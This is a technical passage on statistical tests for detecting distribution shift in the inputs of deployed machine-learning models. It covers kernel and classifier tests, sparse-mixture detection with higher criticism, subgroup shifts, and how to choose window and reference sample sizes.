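Both kernel methods may have performed below their best. The deep kernel used network designs from earlier experiments. MMDAgg used eleven Laplace kernels with bandwidths 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the median distance. At these bandwidths the kernel is almost linear in distance, so all eleven tests are nearly the same. MMDAgg's developers later ran the benchmark with other settings.

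The per-feature tests on classifier probabilities had an advantage that the table doesn't show. Their classifier had already been trained on 40,000 or 50,000 labelled images, while the AutoML scores came only from the two samples. A service that already has a trained model gets this advantage without extra labelling or training. The advantage accounts for much of the per-feature tests' lead at small sample sizes, but the AutoML scores were eight percentage points ahead at 10,000 images.

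Kübler and colleagues also trained a version of their test on these classifier probabilities instead of raw pixels. The next table compares the two versions on selected shifts. Each figure is an average over only about 30 runs, so a difference of ten percentage points could be due to chance.

| Shift | Raw pixels, 100 images | Probabilities, 100 images | Raw pixels, 10,000 | Probabilities, 10,000 |
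|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest pixel noise | 40% | 3% | 80% | 3% |
| Strongest pixel noise | 67% | 57% | 100% | 90% |
| Adversarial changes | 37% | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| Removal of images from one class | 50% | 77% | 97% | 97% |

Using the pretrained classifier's output probabilities helped the test detect class removal and adversarial changes when images were scarce. With 10,000 images the benefit disappeared, because the test could learn the same differences from pixels. For the weakest noise, more images didn't improve the probability-based test at all, because such noise barely changes the classifier's outputs.

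### Windows of a few dozen inputs

A window of 20 inputs doesn't contain enough data to train a learned test. Disagreement tests, which Tom Ginsberg and colleagues introduced, get most of their information from the deployed model's labelled training data instead. They train additional models to agree with the deployed model on that data and disagree with it on as many window inputs as possible.

If the window comes from the original distribution, these two aims conflict, because a model that disagrees with the deployed one on ordinary inputs also tends to disagree with it on similar training inputs. If the window has shifted to a region where the training data do little to constrain predictions, the new models can disagree with the deployed one there and still match it on the training inputs. The test compares the amount of disagreement with what the same procedure produces on unshifted windows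 of equal size.

This approach is meant to detect shifts that could make the model's predictions unreliable, and it may miss a change that leaves them well determined. It also takes more work to run than a permutation test, because the engineer has to keep the labelled training data, train new models for every window, and repeat the procedure on many unshifted windows to set the threshold.

### When learning pays for its data

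Kim and colleagues recommend a specialised test when data are scarce and the engineer can say what kind of change matters. They recommend a flexible classifier when the possible differences are hard to specify and the data are abundant and highly structured, as images are. The benchmark supports this advice, since the classifier overtakes MMDAgg at around 100 images per sample. That threshold will differ for other data and other learners.

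Giving up half the data matters less than how much better the learned test could be than one with a standard kernel. In an earlier example, every third of 768 coin flips recorded whether two others agreed, and MMD needed about 450,000 inputs per sample to detect this. A search through all 75 million possible triples could find the rule with about 40 window inputs, because any given triple has only a 2⁻⁴⁰ probability of satisfying it in all 40 by chance.

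But that search works because it looks for rules about triples. A general-purpose network trained on the same 40 inputs would almost certainly memorise them and do no better than chance on the rest. Before relying on a learned test, an engineer can check for this by simulating a plausible shift and measuring held-out accuracy at the planned window size. If the accuracy is close to 50%, the formula for M shows how many more held-out inputs the test would need, and a test without training will often need fewer.

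## Shifts that touch only a small fraction of traffic

A classifier's held-out accuracy can also stay near 50% because most of the window hasn't changed. For example, a new phone model may supply 1% of the uploaded pictures while the other 99% come from the same cameras as before. Statisticians describe such a window as a mixture,

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

where P is the reference distribution, R is the distribution of the affected inputs, and ε is the affected fraction. Each input in the window comes from R with probability ε.

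### Why averages need 1/ε² times as many inputs

If the mean of R differs from the mean of P by δ, the mean of the window differs by only εδ, because the unaffected inputs contribute nothing to the difference. The standardised shift falls from Ψ to εΨ. The sample size for a test of means is proportional to 1/Ψ², so it rises by a factor of 1/ε². The test needs 100 times as many inputs when the shift affects 10% of traffic, and 10,000 times as many when it affects 1%.

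Kernel tests lose power in the same way. MMD is a distance between two averages, one over each distribution, so the MMD between P and Q is exactly ε times the MMD between P and R, and MMD² is ε² times as large. The noise in the full estimate of MMD² falls as 1/n for a weak shift, so the required sample size again grows as 1/ε². For the linear-time version, it grows as 1/ε⁴, a factor of 100 million at 1%. The gap that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures also shrinks in proportion to ε, and the required sample size grows as 1/ε².

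### The ceiling on a classifier's accuracy

Suppose a classifier flags a share f of ordinary inputs and a share g of affected ones as "window". It then flags f of the reference sample and (1 − ε)f + εg of the window, a difference of ε(g − f). Its average accuracy on the two samples is 0.5 plus half this difference, so it can't exceed

0.5 + ε/2

At ε = 1%, even the best possible classifier is right only 50.5% of the time. The held-out formula from the previous section then gives about 3.1/ε², or 31,000, inputs per sample.

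A classifier that flags every affected input and nothing else needs far fewer inputs, because it doesn't use both labels equally often. If the two samples are the same size and there is no shift, each flagged input is equally likely to come from the reference sample or the window. The probability that five flagged inputs all come from the window is then 1/32, so that result is significant at the 5% level. A window of about 670 inputs contains at least five affected ones 80% of the time.

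Training such a classifier is harder than using it. Of 1,000 training inputs from the window, only about ten are affected. The other 990 are also labeled "window" although they look like reference inputs, so the network has to learn what the ten have in common without labels that identify them.

### The smallest window that could work

A window with no affected inputs looks exactly like a window from P, so a 5% test flags it 5% of the time. A window of m inputs misses R entirely with probability (1 − ε)^m. The power of any 5% test is therefore at most

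1 − 0.95(1 − ε)^m

Reaching 80% power takes at least about 1.56/ε inputs, no matter how different R is from P or how well the engineer knows both. The table compares this minimum with the two 1/ε² laws. The last column assumes 768 uncorrelated features and a shift of Ψ = 1 among the affected inputs.

| Affected fraction | Floor for any test | Classifier at its ceiling, both labels used equally | Test of means |
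|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 310 | 20,300 |
| 1% | 156 | 31,000 | 2.0 million |
| 0.1% | 1,558 | 3.1 million | 203 million |

When a shift affects 1% of traffic, the floor is about 13,000 times lower than the number of samples the test of means requires. A test can approach the floor only if an affected input is recognisable on its own.

### One unusual picture or a common direction

Suppose 1% of inputs shift by Ψ = 15 in 768 dimensions. The window's mean then moves by 0.15, and the Chen-Qin test needs 203/0.15² ≈ 9,000 inputs per sample.

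An outlier test can instead use each vector's squared distance from the reference mean. With σ = 1, this distance averages 768 for ordinary Gaussian inputs, with a standard deviation of 39, and 993 for affected inputs, with a standard deviation of 49. The test flags the window if any squared distance has a p-value below 0.05/m, which corrects for testing m inputs. With m = 163, the threshold is about 909, and 96% of affected inputs exceed it. The test then has 80% power with only seven more inputs than the floor.

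This calculation assumes that the engineer knows the reference distribution well enough to set a threshold that one ordinary input in 3,260 exceeds. Without a model of the lengths, the engineer can instead raise an alarm if the longest vector in the reference sample and window combined comes from the window. With no shift, this happens with probability m/(N + m), so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% if the reference sample is at least 19 times as large as the window. For m = 163, that takes about 3,100 reference inputs, and the power stays close to 80%.

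At Ψ = 5, the outlier test fails. The affected inputs' average squared length is 793, only 0.64 standard deviations above the average for ordinary inputs, and the longest vector in the window is almost always an ordinary one.

| Test at d = 768 and ε = 1% | Ψ = 15 | Ψ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen-Qin test, inputs per sample | 9,000 | 81,000 |
| Outlier test on squared length, window size | 163 | out of reach |
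| Outlier test along a known direction, window size | 156 | 165 |
| Floor for any test, window size | 156 | 156 |

The third row shows that at Ψ = 5, an engineer who knows which direction the affected inputs moved in can still recognise them easily. Projected onto that direction, they lie five standard deviations from the rest. The length also includes noise from 767 irrelevant directions, which hides the difference.

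The Chen-Qin test still works at Ψ = 5 because it compares inputs with each other, and the affected inputs all move in the same direction. This common shift also adds about εΨ² = 0.25 to the window's variance along that direction. By a standard result on large random matrices, the direction of largest variance in the window starts to stand out when the added variance exceeds √(d/m), which happens at about 12,500 inputs if the reference covariance is known to be σ²I. With a known reference mean, the test of means needs about 41,000. A covariance test may therefore need less data when a small group has moved a moderate distance, although real features are correlated, which makes the direction of the shift harder to spot.

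### Counting high scores

Many monitors reduce each input to one score, such as an outlier score or a projection. Suppose ordinary scores follow a standard normal distribution and affected scores have the same spread but a mean of μ. If μ is moderate, no single score is conclusive and the average hardly moves, but there may be more fairly high scores than expected without a shift.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed a test for this excess from a remark by the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist proudly reports that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested comparing the observed number with the expected number, in units of its standard deviation. Donoho and Jin make this comparison at every significance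 level and take the largest result. With the p-values of m scores sorted so that p₁ is the smallest, the statistic is

HC = max over i of √m · (i/m − pᵢ)/√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

They call this statistic "higher criticism". They recommend ignoring p-values below 1/m in samples of realistic size, because one extreme score can otherwise dominate the statistic even when there is no shift.

In their simulations, they replaced 1,000 of a million ordinary scores with scores shifted by 2.04. About 337 ordinary scores should exceed 3.4, and the shifted ones add about 86, an excess of 4.7 standard deviations. By their approximation, the 5% alarm threshold for higher criticism is about 3.5, so that test has more than 80% power. A test of the average score would have 65% power, and a corrected test of the highest score would have 42%.

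The next table gives the window sizes needed for 80% power at ε = 1% when the distribution of ordinary scores is known. The middle column is for an engineer who knows the best threshold in advance and counts the scores above it.

| Shift of affected scores | Average score | Scores above the best threshold | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 62,000 | 67,000 | out of reach |
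| 2 standard deviations | 15,700 | 4,800 | 58,000 |
| 3 standard deviations | 7,100 | 680 | 760 |
| 5 standard deviations | 2,700 | 165 | 165 |

Higher criticism has to search for the threshold, so it needs more inputs than the middle column shows. At a shift of two standard deviations, it needs roughly 12,000. That is fewer than tests based on the average or highest score need, though the saving over the average is not a large factor. Counting helps most when shifted scores are distinct enough to collect in the tail but too close to ordinary scores to identify individual inputs as shifted.

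### The detection boundary

How weak and rare can a shift be before every test fails? The statisticians Yuri Ingster and Jiashun Jin answered this independently for normal scores. They write the affected fraction as ε = m^(−β) and the shift as μ = √(2r·log m), so that β measures rarity and r measures strength. For β between 1/2 and 1, the boundary is

- r = β − 1/2 when β is at most 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is above 3/4

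If r is above the boundary, both error rates of the likelihood ratio test tend to zero as the window grows. If r is below it, no test does better than random alarms in the limit. The likelihood ratio test requires the values of ε and μ, but Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without them. A corrected test of the highest score matches higher criticism only when β is at least 3/4, meaning that affected inputs are very rare.

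The first line of the boundary has a simple interpretation. Substituting the definitions of β and r turns it into

m = 1/(ε²·e^(μ²))

This is the 1/ε² law divided by a factor that grows very quickly with the separation between affected and ordinary scores. Once the separation is large enough, the second line applies, and for very large shifts the required window approaches the 1/ε floor.

The boundary can't be used to calculate the required sample size. If 30 scores in a window of 10,000 are affected, β is 0.63 and the boundary is at a shift of 1.55 standard deviations. At that shift, a test that counts scores above a threshold has only about 16% power, even with the best threshold. Reaching 80% power takes a shift of about 2.6 standard deviations. Donoho and Jin warn that the samples needed close to the boundary can be enormous. For one case on the detectable side, they calculate an expected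 excess of 2.29 standard deviations at ten billion scores, which is less than the 2.50 that higher criticism typically reaches at that size without any shift.

Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extend the detection boundary well beyond normal distributions and show that higher criticism attains it under mild conditions. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes a surprising change in the detection problem when the variance of the affected scores can differ from the ordinary variance.

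### Unknown references and many features

This theory assumes a known null distribution and a single score per input. These assumptions rarely hold in monitoring, where the engineer usually has only a reference sample and the inputs have hundreds of features. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) stresses that the main earlier results assume a known null distribution.

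Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, removes the first assumption for scores that shift upwards. The two-sample statistic is

HC = max over t of √(Nm/(N + m)) · (F(t) − G(t))/√(H(t)(1 − H(t)))

where F(t), G(t) and H(t) are the shares of reference, window and pooled scores at or below t. The numerator is the gap that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to the tails, where a gap of a few scores can be significant. For a family of distributions that includes the normal, Huang proves that this test reaches the same boundary as if the reference distribution were known, provided that the two samples grow in proportion and the reference sample is at least as large as the window. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wilcoxon tests have no power in the limit when ε shrinks faster than 1/√m.

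Huang also studies an even simpler test, which ranks the pooled scores from highest to lowest and counts how many window scores come before the first reference score. With equal sample sizes, a count of five is significant at the 5% level. Like the test of the highest score, this test reaches the boundary only when affected inputs are very rare.

The second assumption is harder to remove. Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, extends the boundary to inputs with many features and warns that reducing each input to one score may discard information a test needs. The general criterion is the squared Hellinger distance between P and the mixture, which is the integral of (√p − √q)², where p and q are their densities. The mixture is detectable when this distance is much larger than 1/m and undetectable when it is much smaller.

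The criterion explains both sample-size laws. If R produces only inputs that P never produces, the squared distance is about ε, so m must grow as 1/ε. If no input is much more likely under R than under P, the squared distance is proportional to ε², so m must grow as 1/ε². A shift of Ψ = 15 in 768 dimensions is close to the first case, and a shift of half a standard deviation is in the second.

Kotekal gives conditions under which higher criticism is optimal if its scores are the likelihood ratios r(x)/p(x). Computing these ratios usually requires knowing R as well as P, but not ε. Donoho and Jin show that squared lengths, which can be computed without knowing the direction of the shift, have the same boundary as normal scores, but only for a fixed number of features as the window grows. With three features, a shift of Ψ = 5 raises the squared length by about ten standard deviations, compared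 with 0.64 at 768 features. *Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection* (Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau, 2015) derives optimal conditions that include the dimension explicitly, for a reference known to be standard Gaussian.

An engineer can avoid much of the difficulty by collecting examples of R. A service that worries about AI-generated pictures can generate thousands of them and train a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated pictures, even if generated ones are rare in its traffic. The classifier then scores the window. *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (Gerber, Polyanskiy and Jiang, 2023) analyses this setting, in which the tester has labelled samples of two classes and an unlabelled sample that mixes them. Earlier work had found a trade-off between the two kinds of data, so a larger unlabelled sample reduces the number of labelled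 examples needed. The 2023 paper uses neural-network kernels to detect the Higgs boson and to detect generated images planted among CIFAR-10 pictures. The approach works only for kinds of input that somebody has thought to collect.

### Detection rates by affected fraction

Rabanser and colleagues also reported detection rates for their simulated shifts by the fraction of inputs affected. The table covers per-feature tests on classifier probabilities and MMD on the codes of an untrained autoencoder.

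| Affected fraction | Per-feature, 50 images | Per-feature, 200 | Per-feature, 1,000 | Per-feature, 10,000 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 28% | 54% | 66% | 44% |
| 50% | 52% | 60% | 72% | 85% | 60% |
| 100% | 61% | 70% | 84% | 86% | 78% |

Reducing the share of images affected by a shift from 100% to 50% should quadruple the number of images needed to detect it. The per-feature tests match this, detecting 61% of full shifts with 50 images and 60% of half shifts with 200. Reducing the share to 10% should require 100 times as many images as a full shift, but the increase looks closer to 25 times. The tests detected 41% of full shifts with 20 images and 44% of the 10% shifts with 500.

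Part of the reason is that the percentage doesn't dilute two of the ten shifts. One always changes half of the images and varies only how many images of one class are missing. The other always fills the window with a single class. With 1,000 images, the tests detected both in every run. Without them, the detection rates at 1,000 images work out to about 43%, 65% and 80%. Averages over easy and hard shifts also rise slowly with sample size, so they can't measure the exponent precisely.

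Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit the 10% case better. That is sensible for strong pixel noise, which makes each affected image look odd. But outlier detection can't help with missing classes, because every image left in the window is ordinary.

### More of a familiar group

Missing classes are an example of a subgroup shift, in which the window contains familiar kinds of input in new proportions. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens studied such shifts on 130,486 photographs of the retina in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024). They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, and its sensitivity to cases needing referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. A change in the mix of patients could therefore change how many cases the model misses.

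The window contained only one subgroup and was compared with the full mix, which served as the reference. The two distributions overlap because the reference also contains the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a share π of the reference, a classifier can tell the two apart with an accuracy of at most 1 − π/2. The table shows this maximum and the detection rates after training on 1,000 images from each distribution.

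| Window contains only | Share of reference | Accuracy ceiling | Classifier, 50 held-out | Classifier, 100 | Classifier, 500 | Deep kernel, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 10% | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures of merely adequate quality | 40% | 80% | 47% | 81% | 100% | 42% |
| Women | 60% | 70% | 4% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The classifier test missed the change in sex almost completely, although the ceiling on its accuracy was 70%. A monitor given each patient's sex would need only about 20 patients per sample to detect that the share of women had risen from 60% to 100%. The difficulty was therefore in learning to recognize sex from a retinal photograph, which people can't do, rather than in the overlap between the two populations. The network needed 30,000 training images to reach a 79% detection rate with 500 held-out images.

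The deep kernel's low detection rate for picture quality wasn't due to the smaller images it used to save memory, since the classifier test detected that shift in 98% of runs at the same reduced size. Koch and colleagues suspect the reason is that engineers know more about training classifiers than kernels.

Shifts toward one ethnic group were also harder to detect when that group was common in the training images. Windows of only White, only African or only Asian patients were easy to detect, and each of these groups made up at most 11% of the training images. Latin American patients made up about 70%, and only the classifier test could detect a window filled with them, after training on 2,000 images. Koch and colleagues also tested images too poor to grade, which were absent from the reference data. The classifier test detected that shift every time with about 150 images from each distribution,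 including those used for training.

All the shifts in the study were large. It also tested windows that over-represented low-quality pictures by factors of 5, 10 and 100, and the classifier test again lost the least power as the shift got weaker. If these were the "adequate" pictures, even the smallest factor raised their share from 40% to about 77%. The study therefore gives little evidence about changes of a few percentage points.

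Small changes in the mix of familiar inputs take many samples to detect, even with perfect labels. Suppose 1% of traffic is replaced by extra members of a group that already makes up 10%, so its share rises to 10.9%. An engineer who knows the old share exactly and can see every input's group needs a window of about 7,000 inputs to detect the rise. If the same 1% came from a group that had never appeared before, 156 inputs would be enough. The 1/ε floor is a realistic target only for new kinds of input, because the number of samples needed for familiar ones grows as 1/ε² once ε is small compared with the group's existing share.

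### Testing within known groups

A shift often affects only one device, region or language. If the service records these attributes, the engineer can compare each group in the window with the same group in the reference sample. The shift is less diluted within the affected group.

Suppose the affected inputs are a fraction ε of traffic and all belong to one group that makes up a fraction g. Within that group, the affected fraction is ε/g, so a test of means needs (g/ε)² times as many group members as it would if the shift affected all of them. Collecting each group member takes 1/g inputs on average. The total number of inputs needed is therefore proportional to g/ε², compared with 1/ε² for a test on all traffic. This is smaller by a factor of 1/g, before correcting for multiple tests.

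For 20 equal groups, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level of each test to 0.25%. At d = 768, this raises the number of inputs needed within a group from 203/Ψ² to about 298/Ψ². The table shows the total inputs needed per sample when the shift among affected inputs is Ψ = 1.

| Affected inputs | One test on all traffic | A test in each of 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| All of one group (5% of traffic) | 81,000 | 6,000 |
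| A fifth of one group (1% of traffic) | 2.0 million | 149,000 |
| 5% of every group | 81,000 | 810,000 |

When the shift stays within one group, testing each group separately cuts the traffic needed by a factor of almost 14. When the shift affects all groups equally, separate tests need ten times as much traffic as the overall test, because each uses only a twentieth of the data and the shifted fraction is the same in each group as in overall traffic. Running both kinds of test, each with half of the permitted false-alarm rate, requires 6% more traffic than group tests alone in the first two rows and 13% more than the overall test alone in the third.

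Using smaller groups further reduces the number of inputs needed only if the shift is equally narrow. Suppose a fault affects one region with 5% of traffic, and the engineer has split every region into five cities, making 100 groups. Detecting the fault in at least one city then takes about 20,500 inputs, instead of 6,000 with one group per region. Each group also needs its own reference inputs, about 300 in the 20-group example, and rarer groups take longer to collect them.

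Koch and colleagues point out that the attributes that matter are often unmeasured or unidentified, so the engineer can't form the right groups. But when several attributes are available, testing all of them takes few extra inputs. Dividing traffic into 20 groups by device, again by region and again by language gives 60 tests, and the stricter correction for multiple testing raises the number of inputs needed by only about 9% compared with 20 tests.

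## Choosing the size of the deployment window

The sample sizes in the earlier tables mostly assume uncorrelated features, samples of equal size and independent inputs. Real traffic rarely meets all of these conditions. An engineer can use the formulas for a first guess at the window size, then choose the final size by simulating the same test that will run in deployment on the service's own data.

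*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hypothesis tests with explicit error rates should replace the sporadic manual checks now common in monitoring medical AI. It cites a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. One of those error rates, the chance of missing a shift, depends on both the shift and the window size, so a monitoring plan has to state both.

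### Simulating the shift

The procedure plants a known shift in clean data and counts how often the test finds it:

1. Choose the smallest shift that justifies an alarm. For sensor noise, this could be the strength at which a classifier loses two percentage points of accuracy on labelled pictures.
2. Choose a representation and a test that respond to this kind of shift. A representation that reduces the dimension should pass the break-even rule.
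3. Set aside clean inputs that played no part in training the model or fitting the representation, and split them into two pools.
4. Draw a reference sample from one pool and a window of m inputs from the other. Apply the shift to a random fraction ε of the window's raw inputs, then run the whole test.
5. Repeat step 4 many times. The share of runs that raise an alarm estimates the power.
6. Do the same for other strengths, fractions and window sizes. Also run the test with no shift, where the share of alarms estimates the false-alarm rate.
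7. Pick the smallest window that has 80% power against the shift from step 1 and an acceptable false-alarm rate.

*A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) uses the same logic in a different field. It finds the smallest change in a population that would overturn an experiment's conclusion, then defines the required sample size as the smallest that can detect this change with a given power.

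The simulation should cover several affected fractions, because the required sample size depends heavily on the fraction. Pullu and colleagues found that their per-pixel test needed 50 images when noise affected every image, 200 when it affected half, and 10,000 when it affected a tenth. The 1/ε² law predicts 200 for half and 5,000 for a tenth. They tried no size between 1,000 and 10,000, so the number needed for a tenth could still be close to 5,000.

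*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) provides a useful template. Its simulations cover five kinds of shift, including a change in one feature's mean, a new correlation between two features, and corruption of 1%, 2% or 4% of the inputs in a window. Kamulete simulated each kind at three strengths, three sample sizes and three dimensions, with 500 repetitions.

How many repetitions are enough? If the true power is 0.8, an estimate from R runs has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/R). A 95% margin of 0.03 therefore requires

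R = 0.16 × (1.96/0.03)² ≈ 683

Kamulete's 500 repetitions give a margin of 0.035. A margin of 0.01 would take about 6,150.

Suppose an engineer monitors 768-dimensional embeddings with a reference sample of 10,000 and wants to detect a shift of Ψ = 1 in half of the traffic. The window's mean then moves by 0.5. For uncorrelated Gaussian features, the power formula gives the expected simulation result.

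| Window size | Expected power | 95% margin with 683 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36% | 3.6 points |
| 300 | 58% | 3.7 points |
| 400 | 77% | 3.2 points |
| 500 | 89% | 2.4 points |

Of these sizes, the engineer would choose 500. The formula gives an exact requirement of 424, but correlated features in real embeddings usually raise it. The simulation accounts for those correlations because it draws real inputs.

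Estimating the false-alarm rate takes more runs than estimating the power. Estimating a rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,825 runs. The false-alarm rate is worth checking even for a test with a stated significance level. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that a p-value computed on scores derived from the inputs doesn't generally have the same significance level for the original question of whether P = Q.

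Random draws from a pool also mix inputs from many days and users, which hides the differences between one ordinary day and the next. The engineer should therefore also test real windows from a period when the service worked well. Such windows are scarce, and even if none raises an alarm, it takes 59 independent windows to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

### How much a larger reference sample helps

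A service can usually store many more reference inputs than it can wait for in a window. For a mean shift, each coordinate of the difference between the sample means has variance σ²/N + σ²/m. With equal samples, the variance is 2σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = 2Nm/(N + m)

A reference sample of N inputs and a window of m inputs therefore give the same power as two samples of this size n. As N grows, n approaches 2m, so the window can shrink toward half the equal-sample size but no further. The table shows this for d = 768 and Ψ = 0.5, where equal samples need 813 inputs each.

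| Reference sample | Window needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 500 | 2,174 |
| 813 | 813 |
| 2,000 | 511 |
| 10,000 | 424 |
| Unlimited | 407 |

Most of the reduction in window size comes from the first few thousand reference inputs. The formula is symmetric in the two sample sizes, so with 406 or fewer reference inputs, no window is large enough to give 80% power.

For discrete distributions, a large reference sample can save more. Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, consider inputs that fall into K categories with unknown probabilities. The test must distinguish P = Q from an L1 distance of at least Δ, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Earlier work had shown that equal samples need n of order K^(2/3)/Δ^(4/3) or √K/Δ², whichever is larger. Bhattacharya and Valiant prove that once N is at least of order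 K^(2/3)/Δ^(4/3), the window needs m of order

max( K/(√N·Δ²), √K/Δ² )

and that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their theorem requires Δ to exceed K^(−1/12), which is about 0.32 for a million categories.

If there are a million categories and the reference sample and deployment window are the same size, each needs 10,000 inputs, ignoring constants and the dependence on Δ. With 100,000 reference inputs, the window needs only about 3,200, and with a million it needs 1,000, which additional reference data doesn't reduce further.

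The extra saving probably comes from learning which categories are common. In hard cases, random variation in the common categories hides a shift among the rare ones, and a large reference sample lets the test treat the two groups differently. When a mean shifts and the noise is equal in every direction, there is nothing similar to learn. The result is relevant to inputs such as product codes or words but doesn't apply directly to vectors of 768 continuous numbers.

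### Several inputs from the same user or site

Twenty pictures from one phone carry less information than twenty pictures from different phones. Suppose each user sends b inputs, and each feature has a correlation of ρ between two inputs from the same user. The variance of an average over m inputs is then larger than σ²/m by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

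Dividing m by the design effect gives the effective sample size. A window with 20 pictures from each of 50 users contains 1,000 pictures. If ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7 and the effective sample size is about 149. Even with unlimited pictures from the same 50 users, the effective sample size could not exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, so the engineer needs more users to raise it further.

If some users send more inputs than others, b is the sum of the users' squared input counts divided by the total number of inputs. If one hospital sends 100 of 1,000 inputs and 900 other users send one each, b is 10.9 and the design effect at ρ = 0.3 is about 4.

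Shuffling inputs individually breaks up these correlations, as it does for consecutive video frames, and makes the permutation threshold too low. For a one-sided test of one feature's mean at the 5% level, the true false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(1.645/√(design effect)), which is 26% for the 50 users above.

The problem is much worse for tests that compare pairs of high-dimensional inputs. Two embeddings from the same user are slightly more alike than two from different users. When the reference sample and the window come from different users, both members of each same-user pair fall in the same sample, which looks like a shift. With equal sample sizes and uncorrelated features, this similarity raises the mean of the Chen-Qin statistic by about (b − 1)ρ√(d/2) times its standard deviation under shuffling. It also multiplies the statistic's true standard deviation by the design effect.

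| Inputs per user | Correlation | Design effect | False alarms, one feature | False alarms, 768 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 5.4% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.2% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 26% | nearly 100% |

With two inputs per user and a correlation of 0.1, a nominal 5% test raises an alarm on 61% of unshifted windows. MMD with the median heuristic should have about the same false alarm rate, because it is close to the Chen-Qin statistic in this setting.

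Shuffling whole users fixes this by keeping each user's inputs together. The test's level is then exact if the users are exchangeable, but the number of users limits how small the p-value can be. With three hospitals in each sample, for example, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, so the test can't detect a shift at the 5% level however many patients each hospital has. Keeping one input per user also restores independence, but it reduces the effective sample size for the 50 users above from 149 to 50.

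Dolin and colleagues assume that inputs within each period are independent and leave dependence over time to future work. They also criticise conformal monitoring, an alternative to two-sample tests, because it assumes exchangeability, and correlations over time and within hospitals violate that assumption. The same criticism applies to a two-sample test that sets its threshold by shuffling individual patients.

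### When a large window detects a harmless shift

With enough data, a consistent test detects any fixed difference, including differences that don't matter. At d = 768, a test on two samples of a million inputs each has 80% power to detect a shift of Ψ = 0.014, or about 0.0005 standard deviations per feature.

In one real example, Rabanser and colleagues found a difference between the sixes in the official MNIST training and test sets. A per-pixel Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of about 0.00006. By the large-sample formula, the same difference would not have been significant with 45% as many sixes in each set.

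Rabanser and colleagues checked whether the shift was harmful by comparing the digit classifier's answers with the true labels on the images that their domain classifier most confidently assigned to the test set. By this check, the shift was harmless. The method needs some labels, but in their experiments labeling 0.1% to 1% of the inputs was enough.

Collecting more data can't prevent such alarms, because the null hypothesis P = Q is false. Kamulete's method, D-SOS, instead tests the null hypothesis that the window is not substantively worse than the reference sample. It gives each input an outlier score and compares how often high scores occur in the two samples, using a weighted range of thresholds. The engineer chooses what "worse" means and can use a score that predicts the model's errors. According to R-universe's *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, the manual for Kamulete's software,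 the reference scores must come from data that the scoring model wasn't trained on, because scores for its training data are biased and make the test invalid.

Dolin and colleagues include a tolerance in the null hypothesis, which becomes "performance has fallen by no more than τ". Suppose a model's accuracy has fallen to 90% from a precisely known baseline of 95%. Detecting that accuracy has fallen at all, with 80% power, takes about 150 labelled inputs. Showing that it has fallen by more than a tolerance of two percentage points takes about 503. In return, a drop within the tolerance triggers an alarm at most 5% of the time, however large the window.

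The same idea works for unlabelled inputs. At d = 768, detecting a shift of Ψ = 0.5 while tolerating shifts up to 0.25 takes about 1,130 inputs per sample instead of 813. The engineer can't set this threshold by permutation, because permutation assumes P = Q, but can simulate the largest tolerated shift and use the 95th percentile of the resulting statistic as the threshold. A tolerance on Ψ is a poor substitute for one on accuracy, since a large change of background can be harmless and a small change in one important feature can cause many errors.

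Other methods test whether a shift harms the model's performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor whose false-alarm rate can stay close to the chosen level when a shift is harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method that raises an alarm only when a chosen measure of risk, such as the error rate, has risen significantly. This method also controls false alarms over the whole monitoring period, whereas 30 independent daily tests at a 5% level have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

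### Monitoring studies that varied the window

A fixed alarm threshold that works at one window size can fail badly at another. Singh ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on unshifted data with 14 features (*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, 2026). One was the population stability index (PSI), a common industry measure that divides a feature into ten bins and sums (p − q)·log(p/q) over them, where p and q are the two samples' shares in each bin. With the usual threshold of 0.2, PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 inputs per day, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150 and on fewer than 2 with 200.

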